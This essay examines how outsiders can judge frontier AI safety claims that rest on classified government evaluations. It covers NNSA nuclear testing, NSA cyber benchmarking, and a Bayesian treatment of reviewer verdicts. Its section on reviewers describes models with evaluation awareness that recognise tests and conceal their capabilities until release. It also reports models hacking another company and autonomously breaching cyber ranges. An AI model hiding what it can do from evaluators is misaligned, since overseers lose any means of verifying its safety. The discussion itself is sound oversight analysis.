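# Justified Confidence in Frontier AI Safety When the Evaluations Cannot Be Published

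## What is withheld, and what outsiders are asked to believe

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Before releasing one, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone cause mass harm, and publishes the findings in a document called a system card. Some of these tests are now classified evaluations, which use government secrets. The testers cannot legally publish the questions, the grading or the results, so the public learns the verdict at most. The US nuclear weapons laboratories have worked under a similar limit since 1992, when the United States stopped conducting test explosions of its nuclear weapons. Each year the laboratories' directors vouch for the weapons in writing, based on evidence that almost nobody outside government is allowed to see.

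Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives no serious help to anyone trying to build a nuclear weapon, and explains that government experts tested the model but the tests are secret. This announcement is a safety claim, a statement that a model lacks a dangerous capability or that its safeguards stop people from using that capability. Justified confidence in a safety claim is belief exactly as strong as the evidence and checks warrant. Outsiders who want justified confidence in this claim have very little information to base it on.

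Real cases come close to this. In its February 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that it runs no nuclear tests of its own and leaves them to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons and their laboratories. Anthropic does not publish the results and sees little of them itself, since NNSA passes on "only high-level metrics and guidance". Anthropic nonetheless determined that the model falls short of its "CBRN-4" threshold, which means substantial help to a moderately resourced state program for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the test scores printed in support all concern biology, and the card covers nuclear risk in one paragraph about the partnership. Seven months later, the table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 listed chemical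 and biological evaluations but no nuclear section.

### How an evaluation works, and why testers keep it secret

In a model evaluation, testers give the model tasks, grade its answers and compare the score with a threshold, the level of measured capability at which they will treat the model as dangerous. Anthropic calls most of its evaluations "rule-out" tests. Each is an early proxy for the danger, so a model that does badly on it presumably lacks the dangerous capability. A "rule-in" evaluation sets a higher bar and looks for positive signs of danger. On one set of virology tasks, a score below 50% ruled out the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern, a score above 80% counted toward ruling it in, and a score in between called for more testing. A high score on a rule-out test means that the test can no longer provide reassurance, but it does not show that the model is dangerous.

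Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. Testers often use a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests, and give it search tools and supporting software. Even then, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) calls its results a lower bound, because better prompts, longer runs or extra training might bring out more.

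Classification is the legal part of the secrecy. A government classifies information when it judges that disclosure would harm national security, and then only people who have clearance and need the information for their work may see it. Developers without that access can still run unclassified tests. OpenAI tested its Deep Research system on 222 multiple-choice questions about nuclear engineering and a second set of expert questions, all unclassified. It concluded that the system "cannot meaningfully assist" in developing nuclear weapons, but added that it could not properly assess certain steps without classified data. Tests that do cover those steps are closed to the public.

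The questions are secret because a good question about a hard step reveals which step is hard, and the answer key reveals how to get past it. NNSA had to work around this when it helped Anthropic build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations, to flag nuclear weapons queries. Its staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. Then, as Anthropic explained in August 2025, they gave the company a curated list of warning signs at a classification level its staff could lawfully read. Anthropic made hundreds of artificial prompts to test the classifier, and NNSA checked that the labels were correct.

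Results can be sensitive too, because they can show an attacker where to focus. Anthropic could publish that the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries in that trial, with no false alarms. A list of the queries it missed would be more sensitive, as would a table of the stages of weapons work that a given model handles well.

Apart from protecting state secrets, testers withhold tests to prevent contamination, in which a model sees the answers in training or looks them up online. OpenAI described this in hacking exercises, where a model could browse published solutions and copy the secret string it was meant to obtain by breaking into a system. Contamination raises scores, so in a test for dangerous capabilities its first effect is to make a model look more dangerous than it is. But if every model can pass by looking up the answers, the test can't show that any model lacks the capability,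 and OpenAI kept some of its tests off the internet for that reason.

Much is closed to outsiders even where no law requires it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results for those models, some of which depended on Anthropic's internal test software and proprietary methods. Classification takes the choice to disclose away from the developer. Anthropic could publish its own test files but not NNSA's, and no company can publish the classified threshold for hacking ability that US agencies set under Executive Order 14409.

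### Three questions about a secret test

An outsider who doubts the nuclear claim may be doubting any of three things, and it helps to keep them apart.

*Was the test run as stated?* A developer has many versions of a model. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 from different points in training, some with refusal training and some without. For its automated tests of biological danger, it reported the highest score any of them reached. Its slower trials with human participants used an earlier snapshot, and Anthropic argued from the automated scores that the released model was about equally capable. Readers can weigh that argument because Anthropic published it. They do not know which snapshot NNSA's staff had for the nuclear tests, whether the safeguards were on, or how many attempts the staff made.

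A test may not measure the danger it is meant to assess. Multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering test knowledge of the subject, but it is harder to say how far that knowledge carries someone toward a weapon, and the people who know best are not free to explain. Developers also lack information. Anthropic wrote of its CBRN-4 verdict that, partly because of "information access restrictions", it had a limited understanding of the likely attackers and of the capabilities that would matter to them. A classified test may well measure the danger much better, since NNSA's experts know what building a weapon takes, but outsiders have to infer this from NNSA's expertise without seeing the test.

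Even if testers run a good test properly, "the model did badly on our test" is a much weaker claim than "the model gives no serious help to anyone". On one automated test of AI research skill, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental set of supporting software as with Anthropic's standard one, so a low score may reflect the testers' tools as much as the model. Sometimes the verdict rests on evidence other than the score. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic had planned to rule out the ability to automate its junior researchers' work. Anthropic ruled it out anyway, mainly because of qualitative impressions and a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could do the job. That decision may have been right, but outsiders can debate it only because Anthropic published the thresholds, the scores and the survey.

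A practice that settles one of these questions may not settle the others. Even proof that NNSA ran its test exactly as described would not reassure outsiders if the test measured the wrong things.

### The laboratories and the bargain of 1993

Three laboratories are responsible for US nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosive, and Sandia handles the electronic controls and other non-nuclear parts. For decades they could resolve a disagreement by exploding a device underground. The United States carried out 1,054 explosive tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*.

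The last US nuclear test took place in September 1992. The next month President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, which suspended testing for nine months and required a complete halt by 30 September 1996 if other countries had stopped by then. Between the suspension and the halt, it allowed up to 15 tests to fix specific safety or reliability problems.

The laboratories wanted all 15 nuclear tests, three of them for Britain. In May 1993 the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, called a two-day meeting to hear their case and invited outside experts to challenge it. One was the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, who received a security clearance in one day so he could attend. In *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019), von Hippel recalls that the laboratories did not appear to have specific worries about the reliability of any weapon, and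 that O'Leary was plainly unconvinced. He says Sandia's director then told her, in effect, that the laboratories "could see it your way" if they got as much money for not testing as they had been getting for testing. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson interviewed ten of the people present and found that their accounts differ, but his version, in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, includes the same offer from one of the directors.

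President Clinton sided with O'Leary against his secretaries of defense and state, and extended the moratorium. The laboratories got the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which maintains the weapons through inspection, non-nuclear experiments and computer simulation, and the White House set a minimum weapons budget of $3.6 billion a year. Gusterson observes that within a decade Livermore went from insisting that only testing could show the weapons to be reliable to insisting that testing was unnecessary.

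The cynical explanation is that the government bought the laboratories' confidence. A kinder one, with decent evidence behind it, is that explosive tests had never shown as much as people supposed. The National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations* (2002) concluded that there had always been too few tests to justify confidence statistically. Even the yearly "stockpile confidence" tests in the final decade of testing almost always used newly built weapons, so they revealed nothing about ageing. In NTI's *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal*, a former NNSA chief scientist adds that testers usually designed their explosions to succeed and seldom to find where a weapon would fail. Both explanations are probably partly right. The people best able to judge the weapons had a large stake in the answer, as a company does when it judges its own AI model.

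In late 2025, President Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, found the order's meaning unclear even after his officials had commented on it. No explosive US test has followed, so far as is publicly known. NNSA (2026) described its underground experiment in Nevada on 30 September as non-nuclear.

### The annual assessment

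In August 1995 Clinton announced that the United States would negotiate a complete test ban, and in the same statement he ordered a yearly report on whether the weapons remained safe and reliable. The report was a tripwire. If the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify a high level of confidence in a weapon type critical to deterrence, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty and test. Congress later wrote the procedure into law. Shalles (2020), in *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process*, describes how it runs at Los Alamos:

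- In January NNSA sends the director instructions on what the year's reports must contain.
- From about March to July, program managers at Los Alamos and Sandia draft a report on each weapon type. Livermore, NNSA and joint military project groups comment on the second of three drafts.
- In August the director hears from the people who looked for faults: a red team, which the law requires to challenge the assessments, and Livermore specialists who have assessed Los Alamos's weapons separately.
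- By 30 September the director signs a letter to the secretaries of energy and defense and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of their two departments.
- By 1 December the commander of US Strategic Command signs a separate letter, drawing on a panel of retired weapons experts.
- By 1 February the two secretaries send the letters to the president with a report of their own.
- By 15 March the president forwards everything to Congress.

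The directors of Livermore and Sandia also write letters. Sandia National Laboratories' *Yearlong evaluation process verifies weapons’ reliability* (2023) explains that Sandia's letter covers the non-nuclear components the lab is responsible for.

These reports summarize work done for other purposes, such as inspections, flight tests and simulations, and no new experiments or calculations are run for them. The work includes what the laboratories call QMU, which compares margins with the uncertainties in them. The reports carry weight because the signatories must commit themselves to specific judgments. Under the U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, each director must state whether any underground nuclear test is necessary, and identify tests that might be useful even if none is. Each must also report anything that impairs the director's ability to judge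 the weapons. The secretaries may add comments but must pass the letters on "without change". If the president does not forward them to Congress, the directors and the commander must brief its defense committees by 30 March. This makes it hard for anyone in the government to keep an unwelcome finding from Congress. Anthropic has described nothing comparable in its partnership with NNSA, neither a named official who signs for the result nor a route to Congress.

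The public cannot read the submissions to the president and Congress, which the law requires to be "in classified form only". But several of the first letters were unclassified and only a few pages long, as Mason (2021), writing as director of Los Alamos, notes in *The state of the nuclear stockpile*.

### Certifying that a device works, and that a harm will not happen

A model's developer claims that something will not happen. Evidence bears on that claim differently than it does on a laboratory director's certification, which is mostly that a device will work.

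The weapon is a fixed design built to tight tolerances. The laboratories have exploded its forerunners, and the military has written down the conditions it must survive. Each sound part that inspectors find adds a little confidence in the weapon. The AI developer's claim, by contrast, covers every user and every prompt, along with supporting software that nobody has written yet. One user getting serious help would refute the claim, but a thousand users failing to get it would not prove the claim, because they may only have asked badly and the next user can learn from their failures.

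The laboratories do certify that some events are extremely unlikely. A US warhead must have no more than a one in a billion chance of detonating by accident over its lifetime in normal handling, and no more than one in a million in a serious accident. Nobody can run enough trials to check such numbers. According to the National Academies, confidence comes largely from the design of the electrical system, which is built to fail predictably and safely when damaged, and from experiment and analysis of how its parts behave. Developers have no comparable understanding of what goes on inside a frontier model. Even for warheads, the safety claim was once badly wrong. The one-in-a-million standard dates from 1958, but when analysts later reviewed the accidents of the 1950s and 1960s, they concluded that the weapons of the time fell far short of it in many plausible accidents. The weapons were not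 redesigned until the early 1970s.

Trusting a safety claim does not make it true. If a model can take someone through the hard steps of building a weapon, it can do so no matter how many people trust the verdict that it cannot. Nuclear deterrence depends more on belief. Gusterson ends his essay with his colleagues' suggestion that what matters in the end may be whether people believe a nuclear weapon works. That is close to true for deterrence, since an adversary who believes the weapon works is deterred even if it is a dud.

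## What the public record shows of classified model testing

As far as the public knows, two US agencies use classified information to test commercial AI models. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) tests whether the models help with nuclear weapons, and the National Security Agency (NSA) leads the testing for hacking ability. Neither appears to have published a score for any model. A third tester, in the Commerce Department, published findings about models until the summer of 2026.

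### NNSA and Claude

Anthropic and NNSA began working together in April 2024. In its August 2025 account of the work, Anthropic did not say which models NNSA's staff attacked during the first year, how many attempts they made or how far any attempt got. The only hint about the results is that the two organizations went on to build the classifier that flags nuclear weapons queries. They may have built it because the attacks turned up something worrying, or equally as a precaution.

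Anthropic published much more about the classifier. NNSA could not share classified knowledge and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, some concerning and some harmless, which Anthropic generated from examples that NNSA supplied. After each round of checks by NNSA, Anthropic adjusted the classifier and they tested it again.

Besides the 94.8% detection rate, Anthropic reported that the classifier labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It did not report what share of the prompts were concerning, but we can calculate it. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. If *h* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then 0.052 × *h* = 0.038, and *h* is about 0.73. So nearly three quarters of the test prompts were about weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that nuclear conversations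 are rare in real traffic, where a classifier has to pass an enormous number of harmless conversations for each one it should stop. The harmless quarter of a few hundred test prompts is a small sample for predicting how often it would raise false alarms there.

Anthropic also did not say whether the final scores came from fresh prompts or from prompts it had already used to adjust the classifier. Reused prompts would inflate the scores. Anthropic did call the testing preliminary.

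The classifier raised false alarms in real use, although it had raised none in the test. Anthropic ran it on a percentage of Claude traffic, and when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, cleared them. Some of Anthropic's red teamers, whose job is to attack its systems, also sent deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged those prompts. Nobody had written them with the classifier in mind, so in that respect they were a fairer test than the synthetic prompts. Anthropic did not say how many of these prompts there were.

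Outsiders can be fairly confident that the classifier test was run as stated, because Anthropic described the steps and NNSA, which doesn't sell models, checked the labels. They can be less sure that the test measured the danger. NNSA's experts know what a worrying conversation looks like, but their list of warning signs presumably left out anything too secret for Anthropic's staff. If the list omits a dangerous line of questioning, the classifier may well miss it too, and the test would not expose the gap because the prompts came from the same source as the list.

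Even a perfect score for the classifier would not show that Claude gives no serious help with a weapon, because the classifier only monitors conversations, and not all of them. NNSA's staff spent their year studying what the model could do for someone who gets past it, and those results are secret. Anthropic's system cards of February and September 2026 do not include them, so the public has only Anthropic's verdict and the name of the agency that did the testing.

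### CAISI stops publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small testing unit in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since its early days. It evaluates models before release, with the companies' consent, and it used to tell the public what the models could do.

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including White House National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the government carried out the president's new executive order on AI, and CAISI would keep evaluating models internally.

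The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which would be a security reason for silence. But it also described a dispute over responsibilities, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the paper only that numerous agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda. Both motives may have contributed, and nothing public shows which mattered more.

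Members of Congress began to ask in August why the reports had stopped, and CAISI still was not publishing in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. A pause to implement the order might have ended in August, when the White House finished the main document that the order called for. By November the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

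CAISI's independence was also in doubt. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there to work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months before, the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios to help manage the center. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason for the move.

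Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. No altered finding is publicly known, but outsiders could not detect one while CAISI publishes nothing. When it published, a developer or academic who had tested the same model could at least compare results and object. The AP contrasted CAISI's unpublished testing with car safety, where government researchers crash the cars and share the data with the public.

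### The terms of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order behind the pause on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 instructs the Treasury, the NSA and the agency that defends civilian government networks to create "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". As worded, the order has the director of the NSA decide where that threshold lies, in consultation with the National Cyber Director and several others. The natural reading is that the director also decides which models have crossed it, since the order invites developers to ask the government whether a model qualifies.

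Section 3 covers only hacking. It does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so a model could go through the whole process without anyone testing whether it helps to make a pathogen more dangerous. A developer's statement that the government reviewed its model under the order is therefore no evidence about those dangers. NNSA's nuclear testing is a separate arrangement that began two years earlier.

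When a model crosses the threshold, two things may follow, both voluntary. The developer can give the government access to the model, and together they can choose "trusted partners" to get it early, so that the operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses before attackers have the same tool. The order sets no level at which a model is too dangerous to release, so a model that crosses the threshold has not failed a test. No official has to declare that a model is safe, either. A government review under section 3 therefore determines only whether the model is a covered frontier model, although a company could easily let that finding be mistaken for a safety claim.

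The order allows access for up to 30 days before the model is released to "other trusted partners", which happens before public release. News reports have generally described the period as the 30 days before public release. An earlier draft had reportedly proposed 90 days. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer a week. Testers with less time are more likely to miss what a model can do, and an outsider who hears that the NSA examined a model does not learn how long the agency had.

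The government may share its assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the section has no provision for telling the public or Congress. It provides for nondisclosure terms and intellectual property protection when a developer hands over a model, so it protects the companies' secrets as well as the government's. It does not require a red team to challenge the result. As in Anthropic's partnership with NNSA, no named official has to sign for the result.

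Section 3 ends by saying that nothing in "this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. That disclaimer doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws, so it offers only partial reassurance to a company that would rather not take part. The government used one of those other powers against Anthropic in the same month.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August the White House discussed it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology. The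 timing was awkward because OpenAI had confirmed the month before that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. A day later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" approach.

At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That goes further than access to covered models, but there is a practical reason for it, because the NSA cannot tell whether a model crosses the threshold until somebody has tested it.

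The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued. In its complaint, quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, it called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Allen (2026) set out the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Allen agrees that the government should test frontier models rigorously, but objects that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products and which customers get them, without authorizing legislation or any oversight from Congress or outside experts. He adds that this administration has punished AI companies before. Earlier in 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

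Allen's argument depends on the framework being voluntary only in name. If a company can refuse and still release its model, the government is not choosing who may release what. The framework's text might settle whether companies can do this, or at least show what officials tell them will happen if they refuse.

In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. It covered the framework, the documents naming the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse connected with it. The administration then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's letter of 30 October and the index that came with it. Officials had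 found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and released none of them:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the group of exemptions that protects presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security dates from 24 May. The government offered this as its record of the legal authority, and withheld it under the exemptions for deliberation and legal advice.
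- The other 28 records are mostly emails to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September. They name trusted partners whom the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. Here the government added commercial confidentiality, because the names come from customer lists that the companies had submitted in confidence.

The index has no entry for the terms of GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the government's grounds.

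The earliest email on the list of withheld documents went out on 25 June, three weeks after the president signed the order and five weeks before the date on the framework. So officials were apparently treating at least one model as covered before they had finished the rules for covered models. The public learned this because an agency that withholds records in such a lawsuit normally has to list them.

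The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This is easy to believe for the emails, because a company with early access to a powerful hacking tool is an obvious target for thieves, and a list of such companies would help them. The case for hiding all seven pages of the framework is weaker, because it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing who decides, how long they have and whether a company can appeal. The threshold may be an exception, since a developer who knew it could tune a model to score just below it. That would justify blacking out some lines, but the government says it cannot release any part separately.

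The secrecy keeps the rules from everyone except the companies subject to them, which were present on 4 August. Forlini could not establish whether the White House kept the rules secret to protect national security or to avoid criticism from outside experts. Some of those experts have proposed alternatives. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for an evaluation clearinghouse independent of the companies.

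### Models that the government held back

In June 2026 the government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which restrict what a company may supply to foreigners. According to Forlini, this effectively took both models off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before they became available again. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

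The Anthropic case shows that a government review can have consequences, but Forlini's account does not cover what officials found, what Anthropic changed or how anyone checked that the change was enough. The only evidence it provides that Fable 5 was safe when it returned is that officials allowed its return.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them. VandeHei wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", but he did not name the models, give reasons for the decisions or cite a source for the statement. The two Anthropic models may be among them.

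If VandeHei is right, the government has been doing something that section 3 does not authorize. The companies may have yielded when officials asked, which would make the scheme voluntary in law and Allen nearly right about how it works in practice. Or officials may have used other powers, as they did with the export controls. The difference matters to outsiders because a company that yielded to a private request can presumably stop complying. VandeHei found it unclear why the administration keeps this stricter regulation quiet.

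VandeHei's main story is the best argument for secrecy in the record. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research and finish it. The work stayed secret for months. In early December the NSA publicly urged organizations to upgrade their encryption and issued guidelines for doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic then announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies added that there was no immediate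 threat and that the newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

VandeHei considers this smart, proactive governance, and it is hard to argue that officials should have announced the problem in July, when they had no advice to give. But for those months, anyone relying on the public record would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The absence of a warning was not evidence that the government had found nothing. The government also decided when to issue the warning, which VandeHei reports came sooner than even the companies had expected.

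### A hacking test that Britain published

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also tests models for hacking ability and publishes many of the results. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. UK AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on the hardest of these, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no way in planted by its builders.

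Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into Zero Energy in every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. These results may leave out runs that stopped early, but *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. The AI Security Institute put that model's median cost at $168. The model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

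UK AISI also published the facts that weaken its result. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the scores do not measure what the public could get from them. No security team was defending the network. A mistake in setting up the range also gave the models more initial access than they should have had. Readers can discount the result accordingly. The NSA's testers may make similar mistakes, but outsiders would not know to adjust for them.

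Readers still have to trust UK AISI that the runs happened, but they know which models it tested, under what conditions and how often each succeeded, so they can judge how closely the simulation resembles a real company. The positive result is also easier to interpret than a negative one, which may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly. A model that breaks into a network 12 times is clearly able to break into that network. UK AISI concluded that the result supports the "Critical" rating for cyber risk that OpenAI had given both models, which gives the public an outside check on OpenAI's rating. The test did not address whether safeguards keep the released versions from doing the same thing, so the public has no such check on a claim that they do.

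The US government worked with OpenAI before GPT-5.6's release in July. What officials learned about the model's hacking ability is not public, whereas the British result for GPT-5.6 Sol is online.

UK AISI built its ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. This suggests that a government can publish something about its hacking tests even when an intelligence agency is involved. But Zero Energy is an invented network, so describing how a model performed against it exposes nobody's real defenses. A test built on unpatched flaws in software that people use would be much harder to report safely, and the NSA has not said which kind it runs.

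## What can be inferred from a verdict whose evidence is withheld

Unlike readers of UK AISI's results, outsiders who want to judge the NNSA's nuclear evaluations or the NSA's hacking evaluations of AI models get at best a verdict without the evidence, and usually nothing. They can still learn something from either. How much weight they should give a verdict depends on how often the testers pass models that should fail, while the weight they should give silence depends on what else could explain it.

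### What one pass is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Before any test, an outsider thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is safe. A reviewer who can see the withheld evidence passes 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 760 of the 800 safe ones would pass, and so would 60 of the 200 unsafe ones. An outsider who hears that the model passed should therefore raise the estimated chance that it is safe to 760 out of 820, or about 93%.

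This is Bayes' rule, which is simpler to apply using odds. A probability of 0.80 is odds of 4 to 1. A pass multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is a safe model's chance of passing divided by an unsafe model's chance. Here that ratio is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, so the new odds are about 12.7 to 1, which is 0.93 again. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that likelihood ratios determine which of two pieces of news is more favorable, whatever the reader believed beforehand. An optimist and a pessimist will end up with different beliefs about the model, but they should agree on which of two verdicts is stronger evidence. If a reviewer passes every model, safe or not, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass should not change anyone's confidence in the model.

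Suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates also passes the model. If the two make their mistakes independently, the second reviewer passes 722 of the 760 safe models and 18 of the 60 unsafe ones, and belief that the model is safe rises to 722/740, or about 0.98. If the second reviewer copies the first, the same 820 models pass twice, including the 60 unsafe ones, and belief stays at 0.93. An outsider who hears only that two reviewers passed the model cannot tell whether the second verdict was independent or copied.

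### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Reviewers often share tests, tools and assumptions. They may also face a model with evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes when it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats testing as a game between an evaluator and an AI that may be misaligned (pursuing aims its developer did not intend). In a well-designed test, the AI cannot tell whether it is being tested or is already in use. If it can tell, it can behave well until release and may fool every reviewer in the same way.

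Suppose that 40 of the 200 unsafe models recognize every test and hide what they can do, and that each reviewer also misses 20 of the other 160 at random. Each reviewer still passes 60 unsafe models. But when two reviewers test all 1,000 models, both pass the 40 that hide, plus two or three of the other unsafe models. Confidence that a model is safe after two passes is therefore only about 0.94, barely more than after one. Adding more reviewers would not catch the 40 either.

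Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. That removes one motive for passing a bad model, but two evaluators with no financial stake can still run the same flawed test. To be statistically independent, they must work in different ways, as rival weapons laboratories sometimes do.

Outsiders would often learn more from a reviewer's rate of wrong passes than from another verdict. In the original example, a single pass from a reviewer who passes 5% of unsafe models raises belief that the model is safe to almost 0.99, which is higher than two independent passes from reviewers who each pass 30% would raise it. A single pass from a reviewer who passes 60% raises it only to 0.86.

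An agency could publish the rate at which it passes unsafe models without revealing any of its test questions. It could estimate this rate from past errors, or by planting models known to be dangerous among those under review and counting how many pass. A reviewer who caught all of 29 planted models could claim, with 95% confidence, to pass fewer than 10% of unsafe models, if the planted models resembled real unsafe ones. That condition is hard to meet, because the planted models would have to hide their abilities as well as a real one might.

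All of this assumes that outsiders hear every verdict. Suppose a developer privately approaches three independent reviewers, each with the original error rates, and announces that the model passed if any of them passes it. Almost every safe model will get at least one pass, but so will about 131 of the 200 unsafe ones. The announcement should then raise belief that the model is safe only to about 0.86. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) studies a sender who gathers evidence unobserved and must then tell "nothing but the truth", but may withhold some of the evidence.

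### Why silence ought to be bad news

Economists have a reassuring argument that a seller who cannot lie gains nothing by withholding the truth. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and cannot lie about it, because buyers can count the apples later and demand their money back. If the seller says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the label promises at least six, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. The seller may as well state the exact number.

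Milgrom reached the same result in a model where a salesman may conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. Buyers respond with what he calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is unfavorable, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. In a version where buyers can take in only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favorable ones, and buyers assume that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. Readers of a short public summary of a long secret review can reasonably make the same assumption.

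Grossman's reasoning would have helped readers of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks from its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the report described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A lower figure would have been more reassuring, so a skeptical reader would have guessed, correctly, that the true figure was only just under 2. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate slightly below 2 and considered it plausible that it had exceeded 2 overall. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

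### How classification protects the silent

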